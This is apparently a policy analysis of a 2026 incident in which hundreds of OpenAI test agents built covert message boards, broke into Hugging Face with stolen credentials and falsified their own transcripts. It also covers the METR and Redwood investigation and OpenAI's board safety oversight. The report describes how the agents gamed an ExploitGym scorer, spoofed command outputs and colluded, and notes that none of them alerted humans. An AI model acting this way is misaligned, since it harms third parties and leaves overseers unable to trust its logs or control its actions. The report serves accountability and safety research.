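Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They took notes instead of recording, because recording would have put people off, and sent participants a summary of the findings to correct. The interviews are good evidence of what specialists in the field do and why, particularly since many of the admissions are unflattering, but they cannot establish how common a practice is across all breaches.

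None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged consultants to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter after it. Lawyers also help shape the reports that consultants do write. One lawyer's guidelines ban adjectives and adverbs, and a former investigator remembered arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether to describe a server as vulnerable.

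Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a consultant lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, the victims of the next breach can point to the other six. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators were less happy with this, and one pointed out that nobody is going to read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block. Without a document, a company's technical staff also find it harder to persuade management to pay for repairs, or to check a year later whether anyone has made them.

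The most troubling finding for outsiders is that several lawyers were less likely to ask for a report when the company's security had been very poor. The reports that exist are therefore likely to make breached companies look better prepared than they are on average. A missing report is only weak evidence of bad findings, though, because so many lawyers routinely avoid reports.

Unlike the typical company in this study, OpenAI published its own detailed account with a long list of repairs. But the public does not know whether CrowdStrike wrote a separate report, or how much the lawyers shaped OpenAI's account.

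### The case for confidentiality

Investigators need to be able to discuss early theories in private, even though some will be wrong. In one breach that a lawyer described to Schwarcz and colleagues, the chief executive immediately concluded that the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had started before that machine was compromised. If every early theory could be used in court, engineers would be slower to offer theories, and slower still to admit their own mistakes. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* explains that privilege rests on the same idea, depriving the public of evidence on the grounds that frank discussion between lawyers and clients serves a greater public good. The article also argues that law firms' advice on breach reports makes the findings harder for a company's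 own staff to use and almost unavailable to anyone else.

The need for candour is a good reason to protect interviews, drafts and early theories, but a much weaker reason to withhold the final timeline, which investigators have had time to check. The current rules also do not protect candour very well, because lawyers who cannot predict whether a court will uphold privilege discourage people from writing things down during the investigation.

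Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping companies' responses to incidents confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return requiring them to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), an article about an earlier version of the proposal, the new privilege would cover a company's internal communications and its dealings with consultants, but not security measures from before the incident. The Sedona Conference (2019), a US legal research group, had also called for a limited privilege that would not depend on lawyers, and for a rule letting companies share material with law enforcement without losing protection. More confidentiality would help investigators but would not by itself leave the public better informed, so the duty to disclose matters more to anyone outside the company.

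### What "external advisors" tells a reader

When a company announces that it is working with external advisors, readers can infer that it has hired outside help and probably takes the incident seriously, but not much more. Such an announcement is easy to make. After its faulty update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, CrowdStrike confirmed that it had hired two outside vendors to review its code, but Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* noted that the company did not name them. Naming a firm makes the announcement somewhat more credible, because the firm risks its reputation and can object if the client misdescribes its work. Readers still cannot tell from the name whether the firm examined the points they care about or agreed with the client.

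In its technical report, OpenAI said that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Much of what OpenAI concluded about the models' behaviour depends on those logs. The phrase "validate key findings" does not show whether CrowdStrike checked them thoroughly, or at all. If the scope of CrowdStrike's review were public, readers would know whether it had looked for tampering in these logs, and for which dates. A description of its method would show whether it had compared the logs with copies the agents could not reach or had only read OpenAI's analysis. A finding in CrowdStrike's own words would show how confident it was.

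Consultants can publish this kind of work if the client agrees. In 2012, for example, Mandiant wrote a public report on a breach at South Carolina's Department of Revenue. In the update that named CrowdStrike, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would publish their terms, scope and findings, but it made no such commitment for CrowdStrike.

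## Independent researchers inside the company: the METR and Redwood investigation

Unlike CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research published both their findings and the terms of their investigation. Their investigators worked in OpenAI's offices with OpenAI's data and models, and OpenAI had to agree to the questions. They still corrected the public account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face and found agents falsifying their own records.

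### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on contract for METR and had posted his 13 points to explore the week before. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening, expecting to stay for two days. OpenAI then invited them back for August 5 and 6 and again for August 15 and 16, so they spent a total of six days on the premises.

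The agreement allowed seven questions about the attack:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' main actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
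7. Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow ones that METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh and had an interest in the answer, because outside academics had built the test.

OpenAI also set the period the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, which ran from the first time a model gained administrator access to the package server, Artifactory, to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) gave a shorter period, July 7 to 13, which is closer to what the investigators could study in practice. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the server and wiped the messages on it. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step between June 26 and the wipe.

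METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators used the models to read OpenAI's logs, so the free use was of little benefit to them beyond the investigation. But it made the speed of their work depend on OpenAI. They could process 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third, and without those increases they could not have covered nearly as much.

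OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public in the report. METR and Redwood had secured one exception at the outset, which let them describe the investigation's scope and terms in general. They also stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let them describe it, METR and Redwood could have changed that statement, and readers would at least have known that something was missing.

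Most of the marked redactions protect OpenAI's intellectual property. They cover some of the context on how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model, some figures on the scale of the runs, and details of how the agents' computing environments reset themselves. OpenAI also capped verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning at 30. The investigators had included more than 100 in their private report to the company, so they paraphrased some of the rest. The redaction about training limits readers the most, because any explanation of the model's persistence would have to start with how it was trained.

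OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and Wijk and colleagues say they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators were limited to the seven questions. They could not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

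The investigation therefore covered the agents' conduct and excluded OpenAI's. The report contains very little information about why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack. OpenAI approved new experiments three days after the July 4 outage. The report includes both dates but does not assess whether the approval was reasonable.

The cut-off at July 13 also weakened the findings about the days before it. OpenAI copied the agents' messages from Artifactory on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran the server, so they could probably have edited or deleted earlier messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents did so, because the agents had little reason to and, in the available transcripts, sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded. But the investigators had no transcripts from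 July 14 to 19, so they could not check.

### The evidence and how they read it

The agents used folder names in Artifactory's cache, a store of recently fetched files, as messages. They began most names with "zz" because their tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put their messages at the top. OpenAI's copy of the cache held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of these were fragments of longer files that agents had cut up to fit into folder names. The investigators reassembled about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 separate messages, and they estimate that the full total was above 70,000.

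The METR and Redwood investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data from its staff. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question or rerun the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

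The three investigators could not have read this material in six days, or even in six months, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. In each of 12 sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records, and rated each example it found from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to use much of the output from several sweeps.

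To estimate how much their transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent responsible but not the action, and for one it found nothing. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

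Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. The investigators' partial explanation is that an agent's environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its transcript. Using a separate method, they estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4% of the record of the agents' activity after the agents reached the board. Other transcripts appear to stop early, and the investigators had no explanation for those.

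GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice for reading the transcripts. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them or slanted its summaries in favour of other agents. They did not catch it lying, but they found that it had missed a large amount of data for a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

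In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval "from the board". Semafor explained that "the board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

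Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because the AI readers' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He considers the main lesson to be that the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than more capable models' ability to help. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check, at least on the findings about deception, but it would not have solved this problem.

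### What they found

#### How the agents came together

By the investigators' estimate, the internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Many of them had tasks that were impossible. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to use the given flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack worked. The academics who made the test estimate that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40% of the target programs. (OpenAI's count of never-solved tasks was lower, possibly because its scoring program accepted flags that models had obtained in other ways.)

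The main message board began late on July 8. An agent had concluded that its task was impossible when it noticed other agents' activity on the server, and it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The count of roughly 1,200 agents on the board is one of the more reliable numbers in the report because a simple text search for the board's address returned a close match, 1,196 transcripts. The figure of about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

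#### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags by a formula that agents could reproduce from public information. Another later extracted a real flag and confirmed the formula, which gave the agents the answer to any task. They worried about how they had obtained it because the ExploitGym paper led them to expect a scorer that would search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag described themselves as "poisoned".

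The agents therefore started several large projects to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into properly, and others tried to alter their transcripts or interfere with the grading. One agent with a large remaining budget coordinated much of this and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked.

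Platformer acknowledged that it had shared the early belief that the agents wanted the answer key. That belief was mostly wrong, but the evidence about their motives is mixed. An AI reader tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

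Many agents also helped with projects that did nothing for their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their runs, usually because they had little budget left or were already "poisoned", and other agents pressed the reluctant ones to go ahead. The investigators saw several of these volunteers crash. A developer that designs tests on the assumption that each agent will pursue its own score could badly underestimate what agents can do together.

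#### What restrained them

Of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, although their reasoning often shows they knew it was outside their task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another proposed on the board that they email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but a different agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

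The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. An accident at OpenAI may therefore have helped limit the damage, so the low level of damage is weaker evidence of restraint or good defences.

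#### Falsified records

Agents found a way to run one command while their transcript recorded another. In an early version, a background program waited for a command containing a chosen word and inserted false text into the result. Later versions replaced the result entirely. In one test, an agent's transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" after a command that should have printed "REAL".

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain false entries of this kind. All the entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues point out that subtler ones would have been harder to detect, but they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated attempts if agents had got that far. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and they rarely reasoned about deceiving people. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents failed to change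 anything already in a transcript.

This finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may keep those logs separately from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or it may have been referring only to attempts to erase earlier records. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither explains the discrepancy.

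### How the return visits changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. During the first visit they asked for more and received about 200, along with the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on August 1, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was and had had very little time with most of it.

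On August 3 the researchers sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling all the data would have taken substantial extra time, but it invited the researchers back to clear up their questions.

On the second visit, the investigators picked out 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and could find the senders of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Its staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. That was a reasonable way to study a break-in, but it was bound to miss much of the planning that had led to it.

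For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified their transcripts. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, for a project stage, when it was the name of the agent coordinating much of the work. Greenblatt wrote that they reached a decent understanding of many of these things only on the final day. Cotra had started with a much simpler picture of the incident. According to Platformer, she was surprised by the number of agents, the extra message boards and the self-sacrifice, among other things.

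If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public report would have drawn on less than a third of the evidence. It would have left out the falsified records and given a poor account of how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits and data, but granting them was its choice, and an investigation that reaches its main findings on the last available day was probably too short. The limited time also left gaps in the final report. The investigators wrote part of it away from OpenAI's offices, where they could not recheck the transcripts, and several footnotes mark details they could not confirm.

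### METR's own proposal

On July 28, one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR described what it wanted from such an investigation in a proposal called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. "Propensities" are what models tend to do, as opposed to what they are able to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to keep a systematic record of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the proposal with what METR and Redwood got.

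| | METR's proposal, July 28 | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | |
| Models, sequence of events and agents' reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Deception and collusion between agents | Yes | Yes |
| Active safeguards | Yes | Their effectiveness was out of scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a pattern | Yes | Out of scope |
| Whether agents would have done worse things | Yes | Out of scope |
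| Causes in training | Yes | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned remedies would work | Yes | Out of scope |
| **Access** | | |
| Running the models involved | All of them | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis; not the internal research model |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the environments to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Nine researchers |
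| Searching the training data | Yes | No, as training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Helpful for a deeper investigation | No |
| **Control of the text** | The Decoder reports no provision on this | OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on drafts |

METR got most of what it wanted for describing the incident, but almost nothing for explaining its causes. To find out whether the agents would have done something worse, for example, researchers would have to test the same model in similar situations. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just broken into another company, but it had encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so supervised tests on isolated machines should have been possible later. Searching the training data would not have required the model and would have carried little risk, though it would have exposed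 more of OpenAI's trade secrets.

The difference in ambition is partly due to time. METR estimated that a full investigation would take weeks or months, so the August report was a reasonable first stage. But the published terms did not include a second stage by METR and Redwood, leaving OpenAI to answer the remaining questions about causes and remedies.

### The dispute over independence

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that he compared it to a plane crash whose investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs after someone has destroyed the wreckage. He was right that the investigators had little time. The comparison to destroyed wreckage is too harsh, since they eventually got most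 of the relevant records, although they never got to test the model that had done most of the damage.

Representative Greg Casar (2026) told OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He objected that the investigators had been unable to study the message boards in use since May or the compromise of OpenAI's systems after July 13. He had asked for the logs in an earlier letter, and OpenAI had pointed to the investigation in its reply. One danger of a narrow review is that a company can cite it in answer to questions the reviewers were not allowed to ask.

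The reviewers were hand-picked, but OpenAI could probably have found more compliant ones. Greenblatt had been publicly asking OpenAI awkward questions, and in May METR had published a report documenting 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at several companies, including OpenAI.

The objection to the scope became much stronger in September, when outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. METR had wanted to ask whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI had excluded this and other questions. Wijk and colleagues hinted at the answer in a footnote, which says several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to improvise message boards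 since at least May. A wider scope would have allowed them to ask where the models had done this.

David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the University of Montreal, argued more generally that groups such as METR have to consider how much scrutiny a company will tolerate, because they depend on companies for the access they need. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no relationship with the company to protect and who would get as much time and access as they needed.

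The investigators largely concede the point about incentives. In a footnote, they write that they were aware their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. In the main text, they thank OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was still running and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

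Investigators rarely admit to softening their wording, and readers should trust them more as individuals for doing so but rely less on the report's tone. Outsiders cannot tell which sentences they softened, but the most likely places are the praise for OpenAI's openness and the choice of what to emphasise. The investigators do not seem to have protected OpenAI in the central findings, which are that hundreds of its agents knowingly attacked another company, none of them alerted a human, and dozens falsified their records. The report omits what would have embarrassed OpenAI's management more, such as an assessment of its monitoring or of its decision to restart experiments, because the agreement excluded it. The restricted scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redaction right or the investigators' tact did.

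Some readers thought the investigators should have refused these terms or withdrawn in public. That might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering better ones, but it might also have left the public with only the company's account of the agents' behaviour, which METR and Redwood's work had helped to inform. Accepting was defensible, since OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in. The terms are harder to defend as an excellent precedent. Early access, unredacted transcripts and a published statement of the limits are worth copying, but other companies could just as easily copy the terms that let the company under investigation set the dates, withhold the main model and edit the result.

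The usual defence of those restrictions is that they protect trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, replies that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Her argument is strongest against the limits on what the investigators could see. A company can show an outsider its training methods under a confidentiality agreement and still keep them out of the published text. OpenAI already had that protection through its right to redact, so it is unclear why it also needed to exclude so many questions.

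On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested, and why it had given them data from such a short period. The report answers some of this. OpenAI declined the broad request of August 3 and later met most of a revised one. It also decided that reconstructing the exact times of each agent's actions would take too long, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The report gives OpenAI's reasons for the initial limits on dates, but not for those on the questions. Blumenthal also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, and what part it played in overseeing the work with outside investigators.

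## What the board's safety committee did

OpenAI had published almost nothing that could answer Blumenthal's questions about the Safety and Security Committee. It had mentioned the committee several times since July, usually in a sentence or two, but never reported a finding or decision. The committee itself does not appear to have published anything about the incident. On September 10, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered media questions about his position.

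Given the silence, the committee's role can be judged only from its formal powers and a few sentences from the company it oversees. The committee may still have been active, because boards do most of their work in private.

### Overseeing a review and conducting one

A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject for the full board. After an incident, the committee can oversee a review that managers conduct. Its members can ask managers for briefings, order the company to stop an activity, reject repairs they consider too weak, and insist on approving a report before the company publishes it. The committee can also conduct its own inquiry, usually by hiring a law firm that reports to the directors.

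Who informs the directors matters most when the managers' own decisions are in question. OpenAI's staff resumed hacking tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package server. If managers brief the directors on that decision, they also choose which documents the directors see, whereas a law firm working for the directors can ask for the rest.

OpenAI's board has commissioned a similar inquiry before. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days under a new board. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a short summary. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the dismissal resulted from a breakdown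 in trust, not a concern about product safety. The summary did not describe the conduct in detail, so readers could not judge the conclusion. The inquiry was more independent of management than OpenAI's review of the July incident, but the public learned much less from it.

### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee included four directors, one of whom was Altman, and five senior employees. The heads of security and preparedness were among those employees, so some members were reviewing processes they ran. The committee's first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

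In September 2024, OpenAI published the committee's recommendations in *An update on our safety & security practices* and made the committee an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair. Altman and the other employees were no longer members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it could, along with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

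OpenAI made these powers a commitment to California and Delaware in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The two states' attorneys general agreed not to block the change, on conditions. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

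Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Under a similar condition listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee's requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign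 by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, quotes this testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

The testimony also weakens an earlier criticism that the nonprofit's control of the company was "illusory." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delayed models are some evidence that it had, though Kolter did not say which models they were or how long the delays lasted.

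| Power | Where OpenAI set it out | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Hear briefings before major releases | September 2024 update | Reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, a 2024 model |
| Delay or halt a release | September 2024 update; California memorandum | Two formal requests for delay |
| Approve company actions on safety and security | California memorandum, through a separate contract | None made public |
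| Attend company board meetings (chair only) | California memorandum | None made public |
| Obtain staff, models and research from the company (the nonprofit as a whole) | California memorandum | No dedicated oversight staff that Not For Private Gain could find |

The power to delay releases would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove it. The approval right may cover more than releases, since the committee also oversees model development. But OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right, and, as Not For Private Gain points out, it has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards, or to resume it on July 7.

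### Who the members are

The committee appears to have five members. Four have served since 2024: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists all four as directors of the nonprofit. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only member of the board that dismissed Altman who is still a director.

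On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, seems to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He was unusually blunt for a new director, writing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The committee now has at least one member willing to criticise the company in public, but he joined two weeks after the technical report and had no part, as a director,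 in overseeing the review behind it.

### What is public about its part in the incident

OpenAI's main statements and its technical report describe the committee's involvement in four places. In its preliminary statement of July 21, OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on strict new controls in its research infrastructure "and their impact". The controls were slowing research, so the directors were at least hearing about a conflict between safety and speed. The California memorandum requires them to settle such conflicts without considering stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI did not report whether the directors had asked for tighter controls or accepted the ones managers proposed.

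Three days later, Forlini quoted OpenAI's promise of a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". It has not explained what this oversight involved. The directors may have chosen the external advisors, approved the limits on METR and Redwood's questions and read drafts of the technical report, or they may only have listened to a few presentations.

In the third mention, on July 28, OpenAI said it planned to "review with" the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once its own review was complete. This would happen under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to its management, so it adds expertise but little independence.

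OpenAI last mentioned the committee at the end of the technical report's plan of action. It wrote that the investigation and repairs "have been subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and then described the two bodies in general terms. It did not say whether the review planned in July had taken place, or whether either body had asked for changes. Earlier in the report, OpenAI wrote that the teams handling the incident had reported regularly to executive leadership, but it did not mention the committee there.

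OpenAI also left the committee out when it announced its most drastic response. On August 18, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were the July incident and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI presented the pause as the company's own decision. An order from independent directors would have been good publicity, so its absence from the post suggests that managers made the decision, although the committee's usual confidentiality could also explain the omission.

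The committee probably faced a harder decision soon afterwards, about whether to release Astra, which OpenAI deployed in early September. According to 凤凰网, the committee has the final say over new releases, including Astra's. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a different model from the same family, with different later training, had regained administrator access to the package server on July 19. The directors presumably weighed this before Astra's release, but their reasons are not public.

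Even less is known about the period before the attack. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's earlier sandbox failures. The technical report suggests that the directors probably did not get a full warning. On June 27, responders following an alert found agents using the package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they could not have warned the directors about it. Kolter's right to see whatever the company's board sees would not have helped.

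OpenAI has since promised a protocol that will define which model behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause the work. The published outline covers safety, security and other response teams, but does not specify when anyone must tell the committee. This is a serious gap for directors who depend on briefings, and OpenAI could close it by adding one sentence to the protocol.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

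The committee also depends on the staff who assess the models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, while the incident review was still running. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which was based on that report, the work had moved to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to studying AI that improves itself. The change came before an expected stock market listing, and OpenAI described it as streamlining.

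On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the two sides agreed on how OpenAI had divided the work. They disputed whether several specialists under one executive still amount to a team.

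There are good arguments for either arrangement. TNW notes that specialists who work beside the engineers can act on a warning sooner, while a central team may just file it. But with a central team, someone has an overview of all the risks. That probably matters more to part-time directors, who need an adviser who can compare risks and tell them when managers are wrong. Jain may fill that role, but she was new to it because OpenAI's previous head of safety had left in July. No public evidence links the reorganisation to the incident, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee approved the change.

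Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, under which it had planned its review with the committee. Not For Private Gain notes that the existing version dated from April 2025. It predated the restructuring, so it did not reflect the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power to stop a deployment, which OpenAI had since confirmed to the attorneys general. It also lacked safeguards for models with critical capabilities, which OpenAI had intended to add before any model reached that level. When Astra came close to it, the company had to work out those safeguards as it went along.

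### What the committee can add

The committee's greatest advantage is access. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to negotiate for transcripts and could not study the causes in training. The directors could have asked to have the training data examined or the encrypted model tested under supervision, and OpenAI would have had little basis for refusing.

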